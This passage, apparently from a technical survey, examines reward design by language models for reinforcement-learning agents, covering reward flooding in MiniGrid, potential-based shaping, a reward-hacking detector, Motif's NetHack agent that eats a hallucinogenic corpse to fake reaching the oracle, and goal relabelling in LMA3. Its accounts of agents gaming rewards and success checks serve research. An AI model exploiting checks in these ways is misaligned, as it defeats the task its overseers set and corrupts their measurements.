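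One-shot code lowered the average success rate on LavaGap, DoorKey-5×5 and FourRooms, the three games that agents won most often without any shaping. The clearest case is LavaGap, where success fell from 64.4% to 38.2%. That drop is about 2.7 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. In LavaGap, the agent has to pass through a narrow gap in a strip of lava, and touching the lava ends the episode with no reward, according to the Farama Foundation's *Lava Gap* page. An agent that already reaches the goal fairly often can learn from the game's own reward, so bonuses are less likely to help and more likely to interfere. Part of the pattern is also arithmetic, since a success rate of zero cannot fall. However, none of the 12 comparisons that Wang and colleagues designated for formal testing concerned a case where shaping did harm.

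### Bonuses that never run out

Wang and colleagues call one of the main faults they found "reward flooding". A program gives a small bonus at every step, and the bonuses add up until they outweigh the reward for finishing.

One program for DoorKey-8×8 paid 0.02 for each step forward, which looks negligible beside a goal worth up to 1. But with a discount factor of 0.99, a common choice, an agent that walks forward for ever collects

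$$0.02 \times (1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.02}{1 - 0.99} = 2.0$$

It needs only about 69 steps to collect as much reward as the goal could give. The episode time limit changes little, because the first 300 steps yield 95% of the total.

The 2.0 is an upper limit because an agent in a closed room has to turn, and turning earns nothing. On a circuit of eight squares, the agent turns four times for every eight steps forward, so circling forever is worth about 1.3. Heading for the goal also earns bonuses along the way, but they stop when the episode ends, and discounting shrinks the goal's reward because it arrives late. If the route takes 20 actions, 14 of them steps forward, the whole trip is worth about 1.1, so circling is the better policy under this reward. The trained agent did walk in circles, and it reached the goal in only about 5% of its attempts.

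A per-step bonus can do damage even when it is too small to make circling the best policy. The agent collects the bonus from its first few moves but may not find the goal for hundreds of episodes. By then it may have learned a habit that keeps it away from the door.

Wang and colleagues report a milder case and its fix. Haiku's first program for one DoorKey-8×8 run gave the agent 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for every step it held the key. Holding the key forever would earn up to 1.0, four times the bonus for opening the door. An agent trained on this program for 500 episodes won 29% of its games. Haiku then removed the holding bonus and rewarded the agent for getting further across the grid than it had before, which raised the win rate to 67%. After two more revisions and full training, the agent won 99% of its games.

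The repair let the agent collect each bonus only once. A program can record that the agent has picked up the key and give no further reward for it in that episode. The key and door bonuses in the first program then add up to 0.45 however long the agent lingers, and it still gains by going on to the goal. One-off bonuses can distort behaviour in other games, for example by making a detour worthwhile, but the size of the distortion is bounded.

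### Shaping with a guarantee

The problem is much older than language models. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), uses the bicycle example to introduce a solution that researchers found in 1999.

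Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of shaping never changes which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can express how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains by moving to a more promising state and has to pay the gain back if it leaves.

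Klassen illustrates this with a row of states leading to a goal, where every step has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward and a step back then earn (−1 + 3) + (−1) = 1, so the agent can keep gaining reward by repeating them. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 from each state to the next, the step back loses the 3 that the step forward gained, and the pair earns (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, the same as without shaping.

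The same cancellation happens on any path. Over T steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{k}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big) = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, with the same discount both times, so only the terms for the two ends of the path remain. Without discounting, a loop back to the starting state adds exactly zero. With discounting, if the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero as the path gets longer, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short version of the proof and concludes that the returns with and without shaping "differ only by a constant that does not depend on the policy". Since every policy's return shifts by the same amount, their ranking stays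 the same.

DoorKey illustrates how this works with a discount. Let the potential be 0 without the key and 0.2 with it, and let γ be 0.99. Picking up the key earns 0.99 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.198. If the agent then stands still, each further step earns 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.002. Discounted and summed over infinitely many steps, these losses come to −0.198. The agent therefore gains nothing by taking the key and stopping, whereas Haiku's bonus of 0.01 per step made this profitable.

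When an episode ends, the agent could keep shaping reward that it gained from the potential and never had to give back. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the usual remedy, which is to set the potential to zero in every state where an episode ends, with a similar condition for time limits.

Ng and colleagues also proved, conversely, that any bonus other than a difference of potentials can make a worse policy come out best in some environment, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. The 0.02 for stepping forward is such a bonus, because differences of potentials cancel around a circle, while the total from this bonus grows with every lap.

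Haiku writes each reward as an arbitrary program that can reward any action or any reading from the game, and nothing in this process leads to the safe, potential-based form. Wang and colleagues note that such rewards do not generally have this form. Checking that a program runs, or that it uses only documented variables, does not test for it.

A designer could get the guarantee by asking the model for Φ alone and computing the difference in fixed code. A poor Φ might then slow learning, but it could not make walking in circles the best policy. Bahrpeyma finds a similar pattern, "learn the potential, not the reward", among existing methods. However, the guarantee is useful only if the original reward describes the task well, as it does in DoorKey. Eureka's programs replace the reward instead of adding to it, and Bahrpeyma points out that this leaves no original policy ranking to preserve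 unless the designer supplies some other link to the task. Adding potentials to a flawed fitness score would not correct the flaw.

### Misread interfaces

Reward flooding usually comes from wrong weights. The other recurring fault in the audit is closer to a conceptual error, in which the program misuses the variables that the game supplies. In MiniGrid, action 0 turns the agent left, 1 turns it right and 2 moves it forward. Some of Haiku's programs had these numbers wrong. A program that treats them as compass directions, for instance, will reward the agent for spinning on the spot instead of making progress. Other programs looked up information that the game does not provide.

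In the audit, the main fault was misread interfaces in the grid worlds and flooding in the robot tasks. Wang and colleagues labelled the programs themselves, and a language model that labelled them independently largely agreed. The researchers also describe a rarer fault, bonuses that are too small to help, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary bad luck in training.

The misreadings are the easiest fault to prevent. For a later experiment, Wang and colleagues wrote a prompt that lists every action number, every code in the agent's field of view and every variable a program may use. Three language models wrote programs from this prompt, and automatic checks found no undocumented variables or invalid action numbers in any first or final program. The audit's error rates therefore apply to Haiku working from an incomplete description of the game, not to language models in general.

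The checks don't catch programs that use a valid number with the wrong meaning. They reject 7 because it is not an action, but they pass a program that wrongly treats 0 as "up" because 0 is a valid action number. Eureka's program that read joint forces in place of foot sensors would also pass a check of this kind.

Wang and colleagues removed one of the variables, a text description of what has just happened, which seems useful for detecting that the agent has opened a door. Success on DoorKey-8×8 hardly changed, and success on KeyCorridor rose from 55.2% to 86.8%. In KeyCorridor, according to the Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* page, the agent has to find a key hidden in another room before it can reach an object behind a locked door. Wang and colleagues suspect that the text led Haiku to write over-specific rules. Chance is also a plausible explanation, since there were five runs per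 condition and the standard deviation was 41 points when the text was present.

### A test for high reward and low success

During refinement, a simple rule checks for gaming after each 500-episode trial. If the average reward per episode is above 0.5 and the agent wins less than 20% of the time, Haiku receives the message "REWARD HACKING DETECTED". This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a win gives a reward of at most 1. An agent that wins less than 20% of its games therefore averages less than 0.2 from the game itself, and more than 0.3 must come from the bonuses. The agent that walked in circles fits this description well.

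The rule also flags an agent that is halfway to solving the game. Suppose a program gives a reward of 0.5 for the key and 0.5 for the door, as one of Haiku's revisions did, and the agent has learned to get both but has not yet found the goal. Its average reward is 1.0 and its success rate is zero, which triggers the rule, and Haiku is likely to discard a reward that was working.

Wang and colleagues report signs of this on KeyCorridor. When they reran the procedure without the rule, success rose from 71% to 100%. On DoorKey-8×8, success stayed about the same (93% with the rule, 95% without). They conclude that the rule causes false alarms and advise raising its threshold or turning it off when an agent is making progress despite few wins.

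The KeyCorridor figures are weaker evidence than they look, because each averages only three runs. In the same experiment, Wang and colleagues removed another rule, which detects when learning has stalled. That rule needs more than 1,000 episodes of data, so it could never be triggered in a 500-episode trial. Removing it changed nothing in the procedure, yet success on KeyCorridor was 18% without it and 71% with it. If chance can move the result by 53 points, a rise of 29 points proves little. Varying the threshold does not support the false-alarm explanation either. A higher threshold means fewer alarms, but average success on KeyCorridor fell from 74% to 53% to 48% as the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.5 to 1.0, again with very large variation between runs.

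Wang and colleagues keep the rule in their main procedure, partly because they think it offers modest protection on the game UnlockPickup. Their three-run comparison does not support this, since agents won 21% of the time with the rule and 25% without it.

The alarms on the running and hopping tasks were certainly false. Those tasks have no definition of success, so the software records a success rate of zero, even though the average reward on one of them is around 2,000. This triggered the rule after every trial, and Haiku responded by removing useful terms from its rewards. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule on these tasks with one that checks whether the reward is rising or falling. This stopped the false alarms, but the agents did not clearly improve. On the hopping task, an agent trained for 1,600 episodes without shaping did far better than the agents with refined rewards, scoring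 882 against 525 for the original procedure with the same number of episodes.

A test that compares reward with success thus needs a trustworthy measure of success and must allow for agents that are still learning. DoorKey has such a measure built in, but for most tasks that people would want to hand to a language model, somebody has to build one.

### How much the diagnosis contributes

Refined code did much better than one-shot code on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor. But refinement also gives Haiku more attempts, more advice and a diagnosis, and its agents train for more episodes in total. Wang and colleagues ran a series of controls to separate the effects of these differences.

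Extra training explains little of the gain. Agents trained without shaping for 4,500 episodes, the most that refinement could use, reached 4.7% on DoorKey-8×8 and 12.9% on KeyCorridor. Agents trained with one-shot code for the same number of episodes reached 57.9% and 54.8%.

Advice matters much more. In one control, Haiku saw only the success rate and the average reward and had to write a better program. In another, it also received a fixed list of common mistakes, including per-step bonuses, but no diagnosis of its own program.

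| What Haiku received | DoorKey-8×8 (%) | KeyCorridor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 68.6 | 11.5 |
| Numbers and fixed advice | 87.6 | 70.7 |
| Numbers, fixed advice and diagnosis | 97.6 | 86.7 |

On KeyCorridor, the fixed list accounts for most of the improvement. The further gain from the diagnosis could be due to chance on both games, and on DoorKey-8×8 much of it comes from a single failed run. A designer who has seen a few flooded rewards could therefore get much of the benefit by writing a paragraph of warnings once.

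Simple selection also works well. Wang and colleagues had Haiku write three independent reward programs, tried each for 500 episodes, and fully trained an agent on the best one. This gave 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8 and 60.1% on KeyCorridor, and neither result differs reliably from the result with refinement.

The strictest comparison used the complete prompt, including the interface description and warnings, for both one-shot and refined code. Each pair of runs started from the same program and random seed, so they differed only in the refinement. Wang and colleagues also added two stronger models to write the code, Anthropic's Opus 5 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

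| Model | Game | One-shot (%) | Refined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2 | 94.6 |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1 | 99.9 |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2 | 99.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7 | 77.9 |

Wang and colleagues tested six differences and corrected for the higher chance that one would look significant by luck. None of the six is significant after the correction. Refinement may still help, because a test on ten pairs of runs has little power to detect an effect. For example, refinement improved four of Opus 5's runs on KeyCorridor and left the other six unchanged. With six ties, the lowest p-value the test can produce is 0.125, or 0.75 after correction, so the result could not have been significant even though every run that changed improved.

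With the better prompt alone, Haiku's one-shot code improved from 58.3% to 79.2% on DoorKey-8×8 and from 31.2% to 52.1% on KeyCorridor, though these figures come from separate experiments. With the same prompt, Opus 5 reached 84.2% on KeyCorridor at the first attempt. The frequent failures in the first table therefore came from a small model given a thin description of the task. Wang and colleagues cannot rule out that MiniGrid's code was in the training data of all three models, which would make these games easier than an unfamiliar task.

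The headline figure of 86.7% for refined code on KeyCorridor needs the most caution. When Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure at its default settings in several side experiments, with three to five runs each, it averaged 71%, 55%, 53%, 40% and 35%. With the complete prompt and ten runs, refinement reached only 46.5%. The corresponding figures for DoorKey-8×8 are all between 93% and 100%, so the result for that task is reliable.

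A miniature version of Eureka's search did at least as well as the diagnosis. Haiku wrote two programs, kept the one whose agent won more often, and revised it twice using only the numbers. With as many model calls and as much training as refinement, the search reached 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for diagnosis. Neither gap is statistically reliable. The search chose between programs mainly by counting wins, so the points an agent collected from a flooded reward did not help that program get chosen.

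## Motif: a language model's preferences as the reward in NetHack

Reward code can use only the variables that a simulator supplies, and many things that matter in a complicated game have no variable. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Meta, the Montreal institute Mila and three universities, had a language model compare pairs of short messages from the video game NetHack. The method turns the model's choices into a reward, so it needs no reward code.

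In NetHack, first released in 1987, the player explores a dungeon that is generated anew for each game, and has to fetch an amulet from the lowest level and carry it back out. There are hundreds of kinds of monster, and death is permanent. *Revisiting the NetHack Learning Environment* reports that no approach has made significant progress towards completing the game, so researchers set smaller tasks. One is to raise the game score. A much harder one is to find the oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fifth and ninth levels. According to *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which defines both tasks, an agent has to go down several staircases to reach the oracle and often has to search each level exhaustively.

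### From pairs of messages to a reward

NetHack displays a message describing what just happened, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!", on 10% to 20% of its screens. Klissarov and colleagues collected these messages from agents that were learning to raise the score, and sampled 500,000 pairs. For each pair, they prompted the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 chat model to summarise its knowledge of NetHack, analyse both messages, and pick the one more likely to mean progress, or neither. The model never received the map or the agent's actions.

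An agent needs a number for each message, not a choice between two. Klissarov and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network, r, to give every message a number, and assumed that the probability of preferring message a to message b is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into ratings. It predicts that Llama will choose a 73% of the time if a's number is 1 higher than b's, and 88% of the time if it is 2 higher. Training adjusts the network so that these predictions fit Llama's choices as closely as possible, counting "neither" as half a vote for each message. The network can then rate messages during the agent's training without further calls to Llama.

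Asking a model to compare states has an advantage over asking it to judge one state at a time. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) argues that a direct judgment may reliably detect success but is often not nuanced enough to rank a state among all the alternatives. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, using web tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack and a simulated robot arm. Only rewards fitted to comparisons worked in all four. Asking for a number from 0 to 5 did nearly as well on the easy web tasks but much worse on NetHack.

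But Llama's comparisons don't determine the overall level of the ratings or how rewards should add up over a game, so Klissarov and colleagues had to set both by hand. Only differences between ratings enter the formula, so adding 5 to every rating would not change the predicted choices. It would change the agent's behaviour a great deal, though, because every message would then earn a reward and the agent would gain by staying alive to read more of them.

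### Two corrections

They first rescaled the ratings to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The reward for a message m is then

$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \begin{cases} r(m)\,/\,N(m)^3 & \text{if } r(m) \ge \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where ε is the median rating and N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game.

The threshold ε sets the reward to zero for the lower half of the ratings. It is meant to remove an imperfect judge's ratings of dull messages, which are mostly noise, but it also removes some correct information. Llama's least preferred messages include one about kicking a kitten and one about kicking at a little dog, and with the threshold the agent loses no more reward for these than for bumping into a wall.

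The division by N³ matters more. Llama prefers some messages, such as one about a door opening, because of what usually follows them. Rewarding these messages helps an agent that would otherwise take a long time to discover that doors lead somewhere, but it treats a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, in a simple example, that even a small reward for an intermediate goal can make it best for the agent to stay there forever.

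With the division, a message earns its full reward the first time, an eighth of it the second time and a twenty-seventh the third. However often the agent repeats it, the total stays below

$$1 + \frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{27} + \frac{1}{64} + \dots \approx 1.2$$

times the first reward. This prevents the reward flooding that Wang and colleagues found in grid worlds, where an agent walked in circles to collect a small bonus at every step. When Klissarov and colleagues removed the division, their agent fell into endless loops. Llama's preferences encouraged it to pick up and use weapons and armour, which is sound advice for a human player, but the agent's list of actions did not allow it to use them, so it kept trying.

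The count depends on a message's exact words. "You kill the newt!" and "You kill the gecko!" have separate counts, so an agent can still collect many rewards for similar events. The correction also applies only to the reward from Llama's preferences, called the preference reward below, so it doesn't fix faults in any other reward the agent receives.

### Outscoring the score

Klissarov and colleagues trained some agents on the preference reward alone, some on the game's own reward for the task, and some on a weighted sum of the two. On the score task, the agent trained only on the preference reward scored higher than the agent trained on the score itself, and the agent trained on the weighted sum scored highest.

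A reward can define a task correctly and still be hard to learn from. The agent trained on the score rushed down the dungeon for the points and gold that each new level brought, and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The agent trained on the preference reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer, which also raised its score.

The score still influenced Llama's preferences. The standard prompt included an instruction to prefer agents that maximise the score, "for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs". Without that instruction, the agent trained on Llama's preferences still performed well, but clearly worse than with it. The messages Llama compared also came from agents that had trained on the score for a billion steps. Their skill seems to have mattered little, since leaving out every pair with a message from a game that scored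 above 700 points reduced the final performance only slightly.

The preference reward also made one way of gaming the score less common. The player starts with a pet, and killing it earns points and keeps it from taking kills the player could have scored. The agent trained on the score killed its pet in 99.4% of games, compared with 33.4% for the agent trained on the preference reward, though the latter figure varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 25 percentage points).

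### The hallucinated oracle

In the oracle task, the agent received a reward of 50 for reaching the oracle and nothing otherwise. Klissarov and colleagues multiplied this reward by 10 and the preference reward by 0.1. Reaching the oracle therefore earned 500, and a message rated one standard deviation above average earned 0.1. Agents trained on the sum of the two rewards succeeded about 30% of the time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such cases, gives 40%. Nobody had previously reported meaningful progress on this task without demonstrations by human players.

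The agent almost never went past the first level, where there is no oracle. It stayed there for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and ate the corpse. In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees every monster as a randomly chosen creature that keeps changing. The agent then approached a monster and stood by instead of fighting as it normally would, even if the monster attacked it. If the agent survived long enough, the monster came to look like the oracle.

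The program then recorded a success. *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, the researchers' post about the finding, explains that the task's success check only tests whether the oracle's symbol is in a cell near the agent's. This is a wrong concept, in the sense used earlier, because the check measures what the screen displays rather than whether the oracle is there.

The paper does not count hallucinated and genuine successes separately. But the agent almost never leaves the first level, so it can hardly ever have met the real oracle, and nearly all of the 30% must come from hallucination.

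The agent had to stop fighting because killing a monster would end its chance of seeing that monster disguised as the oracle. If the disguise changes every turn and there are 400 equally likely disguises, the agent would have to spend roughly 143 turns beside one monster for a 30% chance of seeing the oracle.

### Why neither reward produced it alone

An agent trained only on the task reward starts out acting more or less at random. To get a nonzero reward, it would have to survive thousands of turns, kill the right monster, eat it, and then wait. It never did this, so it had nothing to learn from.

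The preference reward taught the agent the skills it was missing, which were surviving and fighting. It probably also encouraged the agent to eat what it killed, since one of the messages it rated most highly was the game's offer to let the player eat a rat's corpse. But it gave no special reward for the oracle and a good one for killing monsters, so an agent trained on it alone had no reason to stand peacefully beside a monster. When the agent was trained on the sum of the two rewards, it already had these habits and could stumble on the hallucinated oracle and collect 500. Training then reinforced whatever had led to that reward.

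Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition. They define it as bad behaviour from an agent that optimises a combination of rewards, each of which leads to good behaviour when optimised separately. They suspect that it could also occur in other settings, such as chatbots.

The definition makes the task reward seem sounder than it was. The reward was faulty from the start and appeared harmless only because an agent trained on it learned nothing useful. A much more capable agent might have found the loophole without Llama's help. On this reading, the case is an example of what Pan and colleagues found in their traffic simulation, where larger networks exploited a proxy that smaller ones did not. Dharna and colleagues similarly caution against assuming that an environment is free of exploits just because earlier methods found none.

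The combination still matters in practice, because training an agent on each reward separately would not have revealed the loophole. One agent would have failed and the other would have played sensibly. Potential-based shaping would not have helped either, because it preserves the ranking of policies under the task reward, which already counted a hallucinated oracle as a success.

The loophole is easy to close once someone knows about it. Klissarov and colleagues made a version of the task in which success counts only if the agent is not hallucinating. Agents trained on the sum still found the oracle, though less often.

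### Small changes to the prompt

The agent did not exploit this loophole when Klissarov and colleagues reworded the prompt while keeping its meaning almost the same. The new prompt called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked Llama to comment on its uncertainty, and asked which message showed "improvement" instead of progress. With a preference reward based on these answers, the agent went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle.

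On the score task, the same rewording made no significant difference. This is plausible because many styles of play raise the score, while the oracle task has only a few routes to success, so a small change in early habits can decide which one the agent finds first. The researchers tried only one rewording, so they could not tell which words mattered. Neither version of the prompt mentions eating, hallucination or the oracle, so reading the prompt is a poor way to predict what the agent will do.

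Agents completed the oracle task much more consistently with preferences from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 than with those from the 13-billion or 7-billion versions. The paper describes this as good performance emerging with scale. However, if the experiment counted hallucinated oracles as successes, the larger model may mainly have made agents better at the exploit.

Deliberate changes to the prompt worked roughly as intended. Klissarov and colleagues added an instruction to favour gold, descending or combat, and compared each resulting agent with one whose prompt lacked it. They also looked for the messages that had risen most in the ratings.

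| Instruction | Effect | Among the messages that rose most |
|---|---|---|
| Collect gold | 106% more gold | "You hear someone counting money." |
| Go down the dungeon | 17% more descents | "You are lucky! Full moon tonight." |
| Engage in combat | 150% more kills | "The jackal bites!" |

The agents did more of what they were instructed to do, but the ratings were only loosely related to the instructions. For example, being bitten is part of combat but not its aim, and a full moon is unrelated to stairs. The combat instruction also raised the rating of the game's prompt to confirm an attack on the little dog, the player's own pet.

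### Gathering preferences during training

Motif's preferences were fixed before the agent started training, and they came from messages that other agents had collected. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) introduced ONI, a system that needs no messages collected in advance. A language model labels messages from the agent's own games while the agent trains, and the reward changes as labels arrive. The model is only fast enough to label a tiny share of what the agent observes, often less than 0.04%, so ONI either stores the labels for reuse or trains a network to imitate them.

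The best version, which used the labels "helpful" and "unhelpful", matched Motif on every task except the oracle, where it still did well. Fitting a reward to comparisons did not work significantly better than using these labels. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the early part of NetHack has too few different messages for finer ratings to matter.

ONI keeps the division by N³ and also tests a cruder reward, which measures how similar the words of a message are to the words of the goal, with no language model to interpret either. With the division, this reward came close to Motif on the same tasks, but without it the success rate was zero on all three tasks tested. A good part of the success that might be credited to the language model is therefore due to this hand-made correction. The crude reward failed when the goal required more understanding. It produced almost the same behaviour for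 "collect gold but do not kill monsters" as for the reverse, while ONI's agents behaved differently for the two goals.

ONI did not address the hallucination exploit. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that agents can hack the oracle task and include it "for completeness", but they report only success rates, which don't show whether an agent found the real oracle or hallucinated one.

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues tried to do without the division by message counts. They showed the language model pairs of short sequences instead of single messages, and changed the prompt to steer it away from repetitive sequences. This worked about as well as counting messages, but only if the model gave its preferences during training and the reward network saw some of the agent's history. Performance collapsed when the preferences were collected beforehand, probably because the agent's behaviour had moved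 away from the examples the model had judged. Performance was equally poor when the reward was based only on the current observation.

In that result, a prompt replaces the formula as the safeguard against repetition. The designer no longer needs to count messages, which is difficult when no two observations are identical. But a language model's preference against repetition doesn't strictly limit what an agent can gain by repeating itself, as the formula does.

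*MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024), another successor to Motif, changes how the system receives its task. A person names a few skills, such as exploring a level, finding the stairs down or trading with shopkeepers, and each skill has its own preference reward. Game messages alone gave the language model too little context to tell these skills apart, so it also received the dungeon level, the player's experience level and what had changed over the last 100 steps. After training, the language model writes a program that decides when to use each skill for a new task.

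MaestroMotif reached the oracle's level in 29% of games. An agent trained for the same task on a single preference reward got there in 2%, and one trained on the task reward plus the score never did. MaestroMotif's skills never train on a task reward, so further training can't lead them to exploit the task's success check. The skills are now combined in code that a person can read. But the person has to choose the right skills in advance, and MaestroMotif cannot do a task that no combination of them can achieve.

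## LMA3: an agent that sets, pursues and marks its own goals

In Eureka, Motif and the grid worlds, people chose the task and a language model supplied only the reward. Some researchers want agents that also invent their own goals, as children do in play. They call such agents autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". People can't write a success check in advance for a goal they didn't foresee, so the agent needs another way to tell whether it has succeeded. LMA3 (language model augmented autotelic agent), a 2023 system, used ChatGPT to invent goals and to decide whether the agent had reached them.

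### Recombined goals and captioned goals

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes IMAGINE, a forerunner of LMA3 that has no pretrained language model. The agent is a hand in a simple two-dimensional world of animals, plants, furniture, food and water. After each episode, a simulated partner describes what the agent has achieved, and the agent stores these sentences as goals. It also makes new goals by swapping interchangeable words. If it knows "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as equivalent, so it can turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree".

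The agent also trains a neural network on the partner's descriptions to predict whether a scene matches a sentence, and uses the prediction as its reward. This reward worked well for growing plants, which need water. The partner had described growing animals, which need food or water, but never growing plants. At first the agent brought plants food and water equally often, but the network rewarded only water, and the agent gradually brought more of it. On test goals that the partner never mentioned, agents that invented goals succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 51% for agents that did not.

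Only 45% of the invented goals were achievable. For example, "Grow red lamp" is grammatical but impossible, and the agent tried to feed the furniture. When the researchers lowered the share of achievable goals, the advantage on test goals was no longer significant. Swapping words also produces only slight variations on known sentences, and *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) notes that IMAGINE learns only simplified sentence patterns.

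Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, had a language model suggest the goals instead. Their system, ELLM, played Crafter, a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. OpenAI's Codex model read a description of what the agent could see and suggested things to do, such as "chop tree". A program called a captioner described each of the agent's actions, and the reward for a caption c and a goal g was

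$$R(c,g) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{E(c)\cdot E(g)}{\lVert E(c)\rVert\,\lVert E(g)\rVert} & \text{if this exceeds a threshold } T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here E turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A perfect match earns a reward of 1. The agent unlocked about six of Crafter's achievements per episode, compared with nine for an agent given a list of valid goals and exact rewards, and fewer than three for agents rewarded only for novelty.

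Of Codex's suggestions, 16.4% lacked common sense ("mine grass", for example), but such goals made up 32.4% of those that earned a reward. Part of the increase arises because the agent can rarely or never achieve suggestions that are impossible or out of place, but removing those would raise the share only to about 20%. The rest of the increase probably comes from how the experiment counted success, since trying an action on the right kind of object was enough and grass is easy to find.

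Du and colleagues also replaced the built-in captioner with one trained partly on human descriptions. With this captioner, the agent was never rewarded for "chop grass", because people had described the result, collecting a sapling. It was also rewarded for things it had not done, often when two achievements shared a word such as "wood" or "stone".

### Learning from failure by changing the goal

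Suppose an agent tries to slice an apple and slices a potato instead. It has failed, but its actions demonstrate how to slice a potato. Relabelling replaces the recorded goal with one that the agent did achieve, and recomputes the reward. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) explains that this is legitimate because the goal an agent is pursuing doesn't affect how the world responds to its actions. The most common form of relabelling, hindsight experience replay, assumes a function that maps each state to the one goal achieved in it. For a robot arm that has to reach a point, the function could simply return the position of the arm's hand.

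Sentences have no such function. Slicing a potato is also using a knife, preparing a vegetable and starting dinner, so someone or something has to choose the description. *A Song of Ice and Fire* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) studied this choice in a text-based science game where the goals were descriptions of objects. One valid goal was "the agent", which is always present. The study found that the partner who relabels the agent's behaviour has to be selective, because too many detailed goals kept the agent from making harder discoveries.

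Relabelling can also help train language-model agents. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, gives the example of an agent that has to find a supplier below a price cap, searches seven suppliers, and finds one just above the cap. It failed the task but compared the suppliers correctly. Ding fine-tuned a small Qwen model on relabelled failures as well as successes, which raised its success rate on unseen web tasks from 17.8% to 26.5%. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to a robot task that the policy cannot yet do. It relabels failed attempts with the simpler tasks the robot completed, so that progress on those carries over to the original task.

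### How LMA3 works

In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) placed LMA3 in a text-based simulation of a kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. Every episode lasts 25 steps and starts from the same state, and the same actions always have the same results.

ChatGPT does three jobs, each with its own prompt:

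- As goal generator, it reads the record of the previous episode and a list of up to 60 goals that the agent has already reached. It writes a new goal and breaks it down into two to four goals from the list.
- As relabeller, it reads the record of the latest episode and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, with the step at which it achieved each one. These need not include the goal that the agent was pursuing.
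- As judge, it decides whether the agent achieved the main goal, its subgoals and each goal on the relabeller's list. Checking the list is meant to catch achievements that the relabeller made up.

The agent's policy is a memory that pairs each goal with a sequence of actions, rather than a neural network. When the relabeller identifies a goal the agent has reached, the agent stores the actions that led to it. If it already has a sequence for that goal, it keeps the shorter one. To pursue a new goal, the agent plays back the sequences for the subgoals in order, sometimes cutting the last one short, and then takes random actions, favouring rare ones. For the first 4,000 episodes, it picks goals at random from those it has discovered. After that, it starts using the goal generator.

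LMA3 discovered about 9,000 distinct goals in 10,000 episodes. This count treats different wordings, such as "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple", as separate goals, so the number of different behaviours must be smaller.

Colas and colleagues tested whether the agent had learned things that people care about by writing 69 goals, such as "slice the red apple", each with a hard-coded success check. LMA3 never saw them. Most versions of the agent learned to reach a large fraction of these goals. The researchers then used the checks to search the agent's memory for sequences that achieved each goal, whatever name the agent had stored them under. This raised success to 98%, averaged over five runs.

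The 98% is good evidence that the agent had at some point done nearly everything on the list. It is weaker evidence that inventing goals helps, since a version without the goal generator also reached 98%. Most of the 69 goals are a single action on a single object, which an agent could achieve by exploring a small kitchen at random. The goal generator increased the diversity of discovered goals only slightly, and less than more abstract examples in the relabeller's prompt did.

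### What a 9% error rate means

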